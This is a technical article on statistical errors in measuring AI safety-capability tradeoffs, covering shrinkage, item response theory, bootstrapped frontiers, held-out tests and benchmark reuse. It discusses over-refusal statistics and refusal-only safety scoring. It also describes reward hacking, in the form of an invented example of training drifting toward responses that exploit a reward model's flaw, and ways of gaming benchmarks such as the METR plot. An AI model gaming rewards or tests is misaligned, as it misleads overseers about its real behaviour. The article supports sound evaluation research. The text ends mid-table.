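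The data don't support a tradeoff this definite. The correlation between the measured scores is −0.67, and with only five versions its 95% interval runs from −0.98 to +0.52. Even if all five had the same true capability, chance would produce capability scores at least this spread out about 9% of the time. The perfect tradeoff appears because the formula treats a rough estimate of the correlation as exact. Fitting a straight line first and shrinking the points toward it causes a similar problem, because even a loose cloud of points ends up close to whatever line the researcher assumed.

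A researcher estimating the slope should therefore use the measured scores, not scores that joint shrinkage has already pulled toward a line, and report an uncertainty interval. Joint shrinkage is safer with dozens of configurations, or in a fully Bayesian model that averages over the plausible correlations.

### Item response models of safety tests

A plain average treats all questions alike. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, point out that a model's average on part of a benchmark depends on how difficult that part is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker.

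Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected one answer per question at temperature 0 and scored it with each benchmark's usual judge. The probability that model $m$ gives the desired answer to question $j$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}},$$

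where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. "Ability" here just means a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards.

The method shrinks ability estimates toward 0 because it assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A question with discrimination $a_j$ that a model has probability $P$ of passing contributes $a_j^2 P(1-P)$ of information. The weight on the mean is roughly $1/(1+I)$, where $I$ is the total information from all questions. With ten questions of discrimination 1.5 that a model has an even chance of passing, $I$ is 5.6 and the weight is 15%. With a hundred such questions, the weight is below 2%, so shrinkage has little effect on a full benchmark.

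The researchers also shrank the questions' discriminations, because the winner's curse affects the selection of questions as well as configurations. They split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and checked them on the other. On the harmful requests of AdvBench, the selected questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without shrinkage and 68% with it.

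Three factors explained 77% of the variance in models' abilities on the eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. A single factor explained only 47%, so one safety axis would miss more than half of the variance.

The strictness factor contains a tradeoff between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures how readily models answer harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful score in 21 models, but the new correlations cover 134 models and lie well outside their interval. The different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The larger study is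 better evidence for chat models in general, although many of its models come from the same few families and so are not independent.

The number of factors is less certain than the tradeoff. By one standard criterion, two factors were better than three, and the researchers say only that there are at least two. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns about drawing conclusions from small sets of models or from models whose abilities aren't normally distributed. In human testing, 134 test-takers would be a small sample.

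The method can also shorten tests. For refusal strictness, 25 adaptively chosen questions gave a typical error of 0.047, against 0.062 for 25 random ones. For contextual harm the gain was negligible, at 0.065 against 0.067. An error of almost 5 percentage points is acceptable for a rough ranking but too large for measuring a 2-point safety tax. The advantage fades as tests get longer. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

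### Hierarchical models

Item response theory is an example of a hierarchical model, which estimates individual scores and the distribution they come from at the same time. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a simple hierarchical model for accuracy scores. In effect, it adds imaginary questions answered at the group's average rate. Suppose it adds 50 such questions, based on the data, with 70% answered correctly. A model with 18 right out of 20 then gets $(18+35)/70 \approx 76\%$, while one with 860 right out of 1,000 gets $(860+35)/1050 \approx 85\%$. The first model had the higher raw score, 90% against 86%, but now ranks lower.

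Newer methods use other models' results to reduce the testing a new model needs. *BayesAME* (2026) starts with a prediction based on reference models' scores on the same questions, then relies increasingly on the new model's own answers. *HSPR* (2026) does something similar for software agents, using actual results for the tasks an agent has attempted and predicting only the rest. Either method could hide part of a safety tax until the developer has tested enough questions, because a newly trained version may fail on questions that similar models usually get right.

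*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to judges' mistakes. Five human-graded examples per scoring rubric are too few to show how a judge's scores relate to human ones, so the paper estimates the relationship for all rubrics together and pulls each rubric's estimate toward the average. If the slope of that relationship is probably below about 0.3 for a rubric, the judge's scores on it are almost unrelated to human scores, and the paper recommends fixing the judge's instructions instead of correcting its output.

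Hierarchical models always produce an estimate, even when the data can't support one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one model to nine agent benchmarks, with separate effects for the language model, the scaffold, the benchmark and their combinations. If two groups of language models share no scaffolds or benchmarks, the data can't show how they compare, so the hierarchical model's estimate of the difference comes from its assumptions. The paper recommends checking for such groups before trusting a comparison.

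### The exceptional model

The main objection to shrinkage is that it penalizes a truly exceptional model. Efron and Morris deliberately included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, in their baseball data. He batted .400 in his first 45 times at bat, which the formula lowered to .290. He then batted .346 for the rest of the season, so the formula moved his average about twice as far as it should have. They note that with $k$ quantities, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate for an unusual one can be about $k/4$ times that of the raw measurement.

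Their remedy is to limit how far any one estimate can move. With a mild limit, Clemente's estimate rose to .334, and the total error for all 18 players was lower than with full shrinkage. A tighter limit gave .351 for Clemente but a higher total error. Limits can also keep shrinkage from fully correcting a fluke. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then batted .316, and his estimate got worse as the limit got tighter.

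Outside information, when available, is a better remedy. Clemente's earlier seasons showed he was exceptional, so the average of 18 mostly ordinary hitters was the wrong value to shrink him toward. Likewise, a researcher shouldn't shrink a model trained with a new safety method toward the average of models trained with old ones. Without such information, the developer can test the apparent exception on more questions, which automatically reduces the shrinkage.

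The objection is most serious for exceptionally unsafe models, because shrinkage makes them look safer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12% of 200 prompts, in a group whose true rates of harmful answers average 4% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the model's measured rate is 2.3 points, so shrinkage lowers the estimate to about 9%. A regulator with a limit of 10% would let the model pass. Nine percent may well be the best single guess, but the 95% interval around it reaches 12.6%. The regulator should compare the upper end of that interval with the limit, or require a test with more prompts.

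## Resampling and held-out tests of a frontier

Shrinkage usually leaves the same configurations on the frontier, so a developer can't use it to check whether they belong there. The developer can check by resampling the existing test questions, a method called the bootstrap, or by scoring the chosen configurations on new questions.

### The bootstrap of a frontier

The bootstrap imitates giving the same test again with a different draw of questions:

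1. For each test, make a table with a row for every question and a column for every configuration.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some questions come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Average each column to get new safety and capability scores, and work out which configurations are non-dominated.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each configuration is on the frontier.

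Drawing whole rows gives every configuration the same questions, so errors shared across configurations still cancel. Redrawing each column separately would make the frontier look less stable than it is. If the questions come in groups, such as variants of one template, the developer should draw whole groups.

Here are approximate results for the five invented configurations from the start, with 200 questions per test and a correlation of 0.5 between configurations' results:

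| Configuration | On the true frontier? | On the estimated frontier? | Share of redraws on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| B | Yes | No | 32% |
| C | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| D | No | Yes | 97% |
| E | No | Yes | 88% |

The bootstrap correctly shows that C's place on the frontier is uncertain, because D is safer and its measured capability is only two points lower than C's. But it also gives D and E high rates of frontier membership, although neither is on the true frontier. D is on the frontier in 97% of redraws because it scored above its true level by chance on the original questions, and every redraw uses those same questions. The 97% is therefore not the probability that D is on the true frontier.

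Rare failures cause a similar problem. Falcon-3-7B had a harmful score of zero, so it scores zero in every redraw, although its true rate could be higher. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.16%. If that was one harmful answer in 625 prompts, 37% of redraws would leave out that prompt. Both models would score zero in those redraws, and Qwen would dominate Falcon because it refuses far fewer harmless requests.

The bootstrap suits test questions better than investment returns, because questions have no natural order. Paskaramoorthy, van Zyl and Gebbie (2025), in *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios*, studied the effect of shuffling past returns before testing an investment rule on them. Shuffling destroys any link between the returns used to choose a portfolio and those that follow. This biases the result, but they found the bias was often only a fraction of the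 test's ordinary noise.

### Why redrawing doesn't remove the bias

Each redraw selects the best scores again, so the bootstrap repeats the winner's curse instead of correcting it. The twenty identical versions all have a true capability of 70%, but on 200 questions the highest measured capability averages 76%. The bootstrap adds a second round of sampling noise to the measured scores, so the best score in the redraws averages about 78%.

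A developer can use the redraws to correct part of the bias, as Broadie did for portfolios. In each redraw, the developer subtracts the winning configuration's original score from its new score. For the twenty versions, this gap averages about 4 points. Subtracting it from 76% leaves 72%, which is much closer to the truth but still too high.

The bootstrap cannot test whether the frontier's slope reflects a real tradeoff. The frontier slopes downward by definition in every resample, so a bootstrap interval for the slope will exclude zero even when there is no tradeoff.

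In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the chains of thought of six reasoning models short at many points and had the models answer 16 times from each point. They then computed frontiers of accuracy against the amount of thinking, assuming a rule that always stopped at the best point. For bootstrap error bars, they recomputed the frontiers 10,000 times, each time redrawing the questions, which were the same for all six models, and the chains of thought within each question. As they note, their 95% intervals apply to one thinking budget at a time, so the band has a lower chance of containing the whole curve.

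On average, stopping at the best point was 9.0 points more accurate than thinking to the end, with an interval from 8.4 to 9.7. But the best point is the highest of many noisy measurements, and the gain depends on how many answers the researchers use:

| Answers per stopping point | Apparent gain from stopping at the best point |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1 points |
| 8 | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 9.3 points |
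| 16 | 9.0 points |

These figures almost exactly fit a bias inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. If that pattern continued, the gain with unlimited answers would be about 7 points, well below the interval. This extrapolation is rough, since the bias may shrink faster once there are enough answers to tell the stopping points apart. The interval couldn't reflect this bias because the bootstrap kept the 16 answers at each point fixed. Redrawing them would have raised the apparent gain further.

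### Michaud's resampled frontier

Richard Michaud criticized portfolio optimization for maximizing errors and developed an alternative with Robert Michaud. As Michaud and Michaud (2007) explain in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, the investor simulates many alternative histories from the estimated returns and risks and computes an efficient frontier from each. The investor then averages the weights of the portfolios at matching positions on the frontiers, from lowest variance to highest return, to get one average portfolio for each position.

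The difference is clearest in the highest-return portfolio. With 20 large US stocks, ordinary optimization put everything into one stock. The resampled version weights each stock by the share of simulated histories in which it had the highest return. This is the same kind of count that the bootstrap produces for configurations. Michaud and Michaud call a stock's share the probability that it truly has the highest return, but the share has the same flaw as D's 97%.

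The inventors received a US patent on the method in December 1999 (Michaud and Michaud, *Portfolio optimization by means of resampled efficient frontiers*). As of 2007, their firm, New Frontier Advisors, was the exclusive worldwide licensee. According to the firm's *Patent Licensing* page, which lists four US patents, users need authorization.

**Why averaging can help.** Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, proved a general result. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights an investor chooses, which depend on the luck of the data, and let $\bar{w}$ be their average over all the data the investor might have seen. Let $R$ be the coming returns and $u$ the value that a risk-averse investor puts on a portfolio's return. If the chosen weights are independent of the coming returns, then

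$$\mathbb{E}[u(\bar{w} \cdot R)] > \mathbb{E}[u(\tilde{w} \cdot R)].$$

Both sides have the same expected return, but choosing the portfolio by chance adds risk. The independence condition holds in most simulations because they draw each month's returns independently from a fixed distribution. It fails for an investor who can predict returns, and Frahm thinks this explains why resampling does well in simulations but could be mediocre in practice.

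The theorem doesn't quite cover Michaud's method. The average $\bar{w}$ is over all the histories the true market could have produced. A real investor has one history and simulates the others from it, so the average portfolio still reflects the chance fluctuations in that history.

In 2003, Harry Markowitz and Nilufer Usmen tested Michaud's resampling method against a Bayesian alternative in *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes*. They made up ten sets of true values for eight asset classes and generated 100 random histories from each set. They applied Michaud's method to each history, then compared it with estimating returns and risks by Bayesian methods and optimizing in the ordinary way. They scored both approaches on the true values, for investors with three levels of risk aversion. Michaud's method scored higher on average in all 30 combinations of true values and risk aversion. The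 result surprised Markowitz and Usmen, and Frahm quotes them as calling it "something of a crisis for the theoretical foundations of portfolio theory".

Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008), in *Bayes vs. Resampling*, argued that the Bayesian player had been at a disadvantage because its algorithm was only a rough approximation. They replayed the game with a more standard algorithm and got sharply different results. They also proposed a second game, about allocating money for one period ahead, which the Bayesian player always won.

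The inventors replied in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen* (Michaud and Michaud, 2008). They described the replay as roughly a tie and attributed the tie to a less reliable way of matching portfolios across frontiers. They also noted that Harvey and colleagues had used only 500 simulations for the Michaud player, against 25,000 for the Bayesian one. They may be right, but the reply doesn't include a rerun to show it. Their stronger objection is that the second game scored both players on a forecast computed from the same history the players had seen, not on the true values. A player who optimizes for that forecast will naturally win.

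Michaud and Esch (2017), from the inventors' firm, later found cases where the method fails too. In *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, they repeated a simplified version of the experiment, without the Bayesian estimates, using twenty sets of true values. Michaud's method mostly won in thirteen, ordinary optimization clearly won in six, and one was mixed. They suspect that the Bayesian estimates were too spread out in the original experiment, which would help explain why Michaud's method never lost there.

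The failures came when diversification didn't help. In one case, French stocks had the highest true return, US stocks had almost the same return with much less risk, and the other six asset classes were far worse, but averaging put money into all eight. Michaud and Esch attribute such cases to the assets, not the algorithm. But an investor who could recognize these cases in advance would hardly need the method. Michaud and Esch also concede that nobody can establish its superiority in practice, because the true values are unknown.

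Tests on real returns have been less favorable to resampling than the simulations were. Frahm's review includes two such studies. In one, of stock indexes from 1983 to 2000, resampling did slightly better than ordinary optimization, but the difference was not significant. In the other, of US stocks from 1983 to 2002, shrinking the covariances did consistently better than resampling. The evidence suggests that resampling often improves on plain optimization when short sales are not allowed, but it doesn't show that resampling beats good shrinkage.

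### Why models can't be averaged in the same way

Frahm's proof requires that any average of allowed portfolios is also allowed. An investor can hold 40% of one portfolio and 60% of another, which makes a new portfolio with a known composition. A list of separate models doesn't meet that condition. If version 7 comes top in 40% of redraws and version 12 in 60%, there is no model that is 40% one and 60% the other. Sending requests to the two at random doesn't give the reduction in risk that an investor gets from averaging portfolios, and a merged model would have unknown scores.

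The nearest equivalent is to average a setting. If the versions differ only in the amount of safety data, the developer can note which amount wins in each redraw, average those amounts and train a version with that average. That version is a new configuration, so the developer would still have to test it.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test removes the bias that selection introduces. The developer chooses configurations using one set of questions and scores them on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new scores are right on average for the configurations chosen. The held-out scores are estimates of the actual frontier. Among the twenty identical versions, those that looked non-dominated would average 90% for safety and 70% for capability on new questions, and the apparent tradeoff of 1.5 points of capability per point of safety would disappear on average.

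The new questions must cover both safety and capability, because selection inflates both scores. They should also come from different sources than the original questions. If a developer wraps the same jailbreak around both sets of harmful requests, a configuration that happens to resist that jailbreak will score well on both. A held-out test doesn't correct for a biased judge, because the same bias will affect scores on the new questions.

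Splitting a test in half to hold questions out raises the standard error of each score by 41%, so the developer chooses less well and then measures the choice less precisely. Holding questions out also doesn't improve the choice. A developer who picked D would learn that D's scores are closer to 85 and 68 than to 89 and 72, but would not learn that B is better without also testing B on the held-out questions.

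### Ten checkpoints on fresh data

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, September 2026) shows what a held-out test can and can't confirm. Its method aims to improve the one-sentence safety instruction in the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, by strengthening the instruction's effect on harmful requests and weakening it on harmless ones. A single setting controls the balance. The team tried 16 values of this setting and saved checkpoints (intermediate versions) along the way.

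They divided 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into three sets of 100, one for optimizing the instruction, one for choosing checkpoints and one for the final test. On the final test, the original instruction gave a harmful score of 13.8% and an over-refusal rate of 19.6%. Four variants of the method differed in what the optimizer could change:

| What the optimizer could change | Checkpoints better on both axes when chosen | Still better on both in the final test |
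|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, as numbers with no readable text | 11 | 10 |
| An added ending made of any tokens | 11 | 10 |
| An added ending in fairly readable English | 65 | 31 |
| An added ending, as numbers with no readable text | 0 | – |

In the last variant, every checkpoint that reduced harmful answers also increased over-refusal. The researchers therefore picked the ten that came closest to improving both, each of which raised over-refusal by at most 1.5 points on the second set. In the final test, over-refusal rose by 1.05 to 1.89 points, and the harmful score fell by up to 4.7 points. One of the ten had a harmful score of 9.1% and an over-refusal rate of 20.9%.

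The final test confirmed that all ten checkpoints gave fewer harmful answers, and each reduction was statistically significant. It did not confirm the 1.5-point limit, which at least one checkpoint exceeded. It also did not show that over-refusal stayed the same. Over-refusal rose in all ten checkpoints, and although none of the increases was significant, a real increase of a point or two would be hard to detect with only 100 harmless requests. The ten checkpoints came from the same method and faced the same requests, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

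The significance tests are also easier to pass than they appear, because their intervals cover randomness in the answers and the grading but not the choice of the 100 requests. Dherin and colleagues sampled five answers to each request and calculated the intervals from the variation between the five rounds. With one answer per request and a correlation of 0.5, a researcher would need about 370 harmful requests to reliably detect a fall from 13.8% to 9.1%. The final test may also not be fully independent of the earlier data, because an AI model expanded the original 100 pairs to 300, and pairs in different sets may resemble each other.

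For the other three variants, a checkpoint passed if its harmful score and over-refusal rate were both below the original instruction's by any margin. A checkpoint with no real effect would pass about a quarter of the time if the two errors were independent. Against that standard, 10 out of 11 is encouraging, but with readable text 31 out of 65 passed, so more than half of those apparent improvements did not hold up. The checkpoint that the researchers named as the best with readable text reduced the harmful score by 3.0 points and over-refusal by 0.8, but the interval for over-refusal ran from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 7.9. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints after testing all of them, so the winner's curse applies again to those figures.

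### Testing until the frontier is certain

A developer who can collect more data can also keep doing so until the frontier is clear. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, October 2026) presents a method for this, designed for arenas, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each comparison counts toward one objective, such as code or mathematics, and a model's score on an objective is its average chance of beating the other models. A model is off the frontier only if some other model is strictly better on every objective.

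The method works in rounds:

1. Compare every undecided model with randomly chosen opponents on every objective.
2. For each undecided model, calculate how clearly the results place it on or off the frontier.
3. If the clearest case exceeds a threshold, settle that model's status, stop collecting data for it and check the rest again.
4. Otherwise, start a new round with roughly four times as many comparisons per model in total and a threshold half as high.

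The method drops easy cases early, so most of the data goes to the close ones. Shan and colleagues proved that it finds the exact frontier with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their underlying scores, and that whether a model is on the frontier never depends on an exact tie. They also proved that no method with the same guarantee needs far fewer comparisons in the worst case.

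They tested it on records from three arenas, with 8 to 35 models and 5 to 9 objectives. The alternatives spread their comparisons evenly over all the models:

| Alternative | Comparisons needed, as a multiple of the adaptive method's |
|---|---|
| The same rule, but without dropping settled models | 4.0 to 16.5 |
| Estimating underlying scores with a statistical model | 1.2 to 18.3 |
| Using raw win rates | 15 to 301 |

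Every method found the frontier implied by the recorded win rates in all 100 trials on each arena, but those win rates are themselves estimates. The trials drew comparisons from the records with replacement, much as a bootstrap does, so they show how quickly a method recovers that frontier, not whether it is the models' true frontier.

The method would need far more data to reach 95% confidence. With 35 models and five objectives, its schedule requires about 6,300 comparisons per model and objective to establish that a model is off the frontier when another beats it by 20 percentage points on every objective, and about 108,000 when the margin is 5 points. The largest of the three arenas has only about 840 comparisons per model and objective.

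These tests did not include safety as an objective, but the same elimination rule could work with any pass-or-fail result, including whether a model gives a harmful answer. It would probably never stop on the twenty identical versions, which is less misleading than producing a frontier with three or four points. When it does stop, the guarantee covers only which models are on the frontier. A developer who wants to know how much less capable the safer models are still has to measure their scores on fresh questions.

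## How optimizing against noisy evaluations hides or exaggerates tradeoffs

A held-out test removes the luck from a configuration's score, but not errors that recur on new questions, such as a judge's preference for a polite tone. When developers train or select for high scores, the top-scoring configurations tend to be those that such errors favor, and a longer test of the same kind won't reveal this.

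### Errors that more data doesn't remove

Write the measured safety of configuration $i$ as

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the true score, $e_i$ is random error and $b_i$ is an error that stays the same however many similar questions the developer adds. Suppose a developer picks the best of twenty versions with scores around 70%. The true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across versions, and so do the lasting errors. If everything is normal and independent, the winner's score is too high by these amounts on average:

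| Questions | Overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 200 | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 20,000 | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 2.6 points |

The first tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the overstatement, but further increases barely reduce it. With 20,000 questions, the standard error is only 0.3 points, so the score looks precise even though it is almost 3 points too high.

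Evaluation errors make the capability given up for safety look smaller than it is when they raise the safer configurations' scores on either axis relative to the others, and larger when they lower those scores.

### Training against a proxy

The best-studied case is in training, where developers often train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then train the main model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, the score it gave kept rising, but the gold model's score eventually fell.

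Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the mathematics behind this. They consider training that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving. Researchers often treat KL as a rough stand-in for lost capability, so a plot of reward against KL is a kind of safety–capability frontier. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

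This invented example shows how the formula can go wrong. The original model gives a poor response 50% of the time, a good one 49.9%, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1%. Good responses are worth 1 and the others 0. The reward model scores poor and good responses correctly but gives the exploit a score of 2.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | KL | Share of exploits | Average reward, according to the reward model | True average reward |
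|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 6.66 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With light training, the two rewards are almost equal, so a developer who checked the reward model then would find little wrong with it. With heavy training, nearly every response exploits the reward model. A frontier drawn from the reward model's scores would rise throughout.

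Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with $1/\lambda$. This is true of errors like the one in the example, but their formula also implies an exception. If the errors are unrelated to the true quality of the original model's responses, training with a given $\lambda$ achieves the same true reward as training with a perfect reward model, but moves the model further from the original than necessary. If errors and true quality are both normal with equal variance, the KL is twice as large and the gain measured by the reward model is twice the true gain, so the frontier is still misleading.

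They also proved that averaging many reward models removes the errors that differ between them. Errors they share remain, and reward models built from the same base model are likely to share some. They did not test these results on proxies experimentally.

Their experiments instead compared training methods with the theoretical frontier for a fixed reward model. One task was making Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, respond safely to harmful prompts. Three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of the frontier. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close, but took almost 10,000 responses per request at the far end of the frontier. The theoretical frontier comes with a proof that no method can exceed it, which a plot of tested models can't provide. But it limits only the reward for a given KL divergence, and a method can reach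 that limit while exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### Reusing a test set

A developer can also fit a model to a set of test questions without training on them, just by testing, making changes and testing again.

Suppose two models disagree on 400 questions, and each is right on half of them. A router that picks a model at random for each question will get about 200 right. A developer tries 2,000 such routers and keeps the 1,000 or so that did better than average. Each of these picks the right model about 52% of the time. A router that follows their majority vote will be right on about 90% of the 400 questions. On new questions it will be right half the time, because every choice behind it was random.

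Real leaderboards have been much more reliable than this suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites fresh-data replications of image-recognition benchmarks, which largely preserved the relative progress of models, and a study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt (2015), is that developers mainly respond to clear new records, which are rare and therefore reveal little about the test questions.

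A plot with several axes reveals more, because a model can be non-dominated without setting an overall record. Extending the earlier calculation for twenty identical versions gives the expected number of models, out of 32,768 equally good ones with unrelated scores, that are non-dominated when they arrive:

| Scores per model | Non-dominated on arrival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | about 1,500 |

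Allouah and Duchi proved a more general result about tests that score models on $d$ criteria. Suppose developers submit $k$ models, choosing each based on earlier results, and the test must estimate the best score so far, within a fixed error, for any weighting of the criteria. The number of test questions needed grows in proportion to $\log k$ when $d is fixed, but in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ once $d$ exceeds some multiple of $\log k$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten. The faster growth applies even if the test reveals only which model is approximately best for a requested weighting.

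This is fairly reassuring for two criteria, but every score the developer sees while making decisions counts as a criterion. If a safety test reports ten categories of harm and a capability test reports ten subjects, the developer is working with twenty criteria, even if the published plot has only two axes. The theorem also describes the worst case and leaves its constants unspecified, so a developer can't use it to work out how often a 500-question test can safely be reused.

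Allouah and Duchi used archived answers to attack four real benchmarks with random routers like those above. They split each benchmark's questions into a set for reuse and a held-out set. In one version of the attack, they saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission dominated. In the other, they saw only new records on the overall score. They then combined the promising routers by majority vote and counted how often the result was a false winner, meaning that it ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

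| Benchmark | False winners, non-dominated scores revealed | False winners, only overall records revealed |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

Each figure covers 250 trials, and the final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. The gap between the published best score and its held-out value was also larger when the attackers saw non-dominated scores. Its 90th percentile averaged 8.4 points, compared with 4.1 when they saw only overall records.

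The attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than most developers would make. The benchmarks had five to ten criteria rather than two, and they measured capability, not safety. Allouah and Duchi say that their results leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

They also tried withholding results unless a router beat every earlier one by a margin under some weighting. A margin of half a percentage point reduced the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities from 93% to 67% when they revealed non-dominated scores, and from 56% to 8% for overall records. A larger margin can also hold back real improvements.

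Overfitting can also happen by accident. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models in 2025 were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, all with publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's estimate by training on those topics, even without meaning to. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

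Reusing a test usually hides the capability lost to safety training. If a developer revises the safety-trained versions to score better on the test but leaves the original model unchanged, the repeated tries inflate only the new versions' scores, and those versions can seem to improve on both safety and capability.

### Unequal tuning

Suppose a researcher compares a new safety method with an old one that is equally good. The researcher tries 50 equally safe settings of the new method and keeps the one that scores highest on a 200-question capability test, but tries only one typical setting of the old method. Scores on the test are around 70%, and the settings' true capability scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

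On average, the new method will appear to win by about 8.6 points. Luck accounts for 6.2 of these, and a held-out test would remove them. The other 2.4 points are a real gain from tuning that will carry over to new questions, but the old method would have gained just as much from 50 tries. The held-out test correctly shows that the new configuration is better, but the researcher wrongly credits the method instead of the extra tuning.

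The opposite imbalance exaggerates the safety tax. If a developer compares a carefully tuned original model with a first attempt at safety training, some of the apparent tax arises because the second model wasn't tuned.

Researchers can avoid both errors by giving each method the same number of tries and reporting that number. If they can't, it is better to give more tries to the method they expect to lose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried many settings for PPO, GRPO and DPO and reported the best run of each. All three methods still fell short of the frontier, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the gap.

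### When splitting the data isn't enough

Splitting the data may not remove the winner's curse if the developer predicts how a configuration would have done instead of grading its actual answers.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) showed this for decisions tailored to individuals, such as which city to send each refugee to. Nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers often fit a statistical model to past data and use its predictions to evaluate a new policy. Some split the data and fit two models, one to choose the policy and one to evaluate it. This works if the predictions are right on average. But if the models have the wrong form, or the fitting method pulls estimates toward a common value, the two models can make the same errors.

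A router for AI models can have the same problem. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 40% of questions on some rare topic. In each half of the data, A has answered 1,000 questions on that topic and B has answered 10. A developer predicts scores by adding 50 imaginary questions with a 70% success rate, the kind of shrinkage described earlier. On average, the prediction is

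$$\frac{400 + 35}{1050} \approx 41\% \text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{4 + 35}{60} = 65\% \text{ for B}.$$

The developer therefore routes the rare topic to B and expects a gain of 24 points, although the true gain is zero. The second half of the data shows the same gain on average because it has the same imbalance.

Bastani and colleagues found errors of this kind in a realistic simulation of refugee matching, designed so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method still reported stable employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the research teams developed estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish real gains.

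They also note that the problem doesn't arise when everyone gets the same treatment, chosen from a limited number of options. This is the case for a developer who picks one configuration for all users and measures its average scores directly. The risk is greater for routers, and for tests that predict part of a configuration's score from other models' results. Unlike refugee agencies, AI developers have an easy remedy, which is to run the router on new requests and grade its answers.

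### Safety scores that reward refusal

Some safety tests count a response as safe only if the model refuses. But a model can also respond to a dangerous request safely without refusing, for example by explaining the danger and suggesting a legitimate alternative. Here are three invented configurations, with all figures in percent:

| Configuration | Harmful requests: refused | Harmful requests: safe reply | Harmful requests: unsafe reply | Harmless requests answered |
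|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 | 98 |
| Blunt | 98 | 0 | 2 | 75 |
| Careful | 60 | 38 | 2 | 96 |

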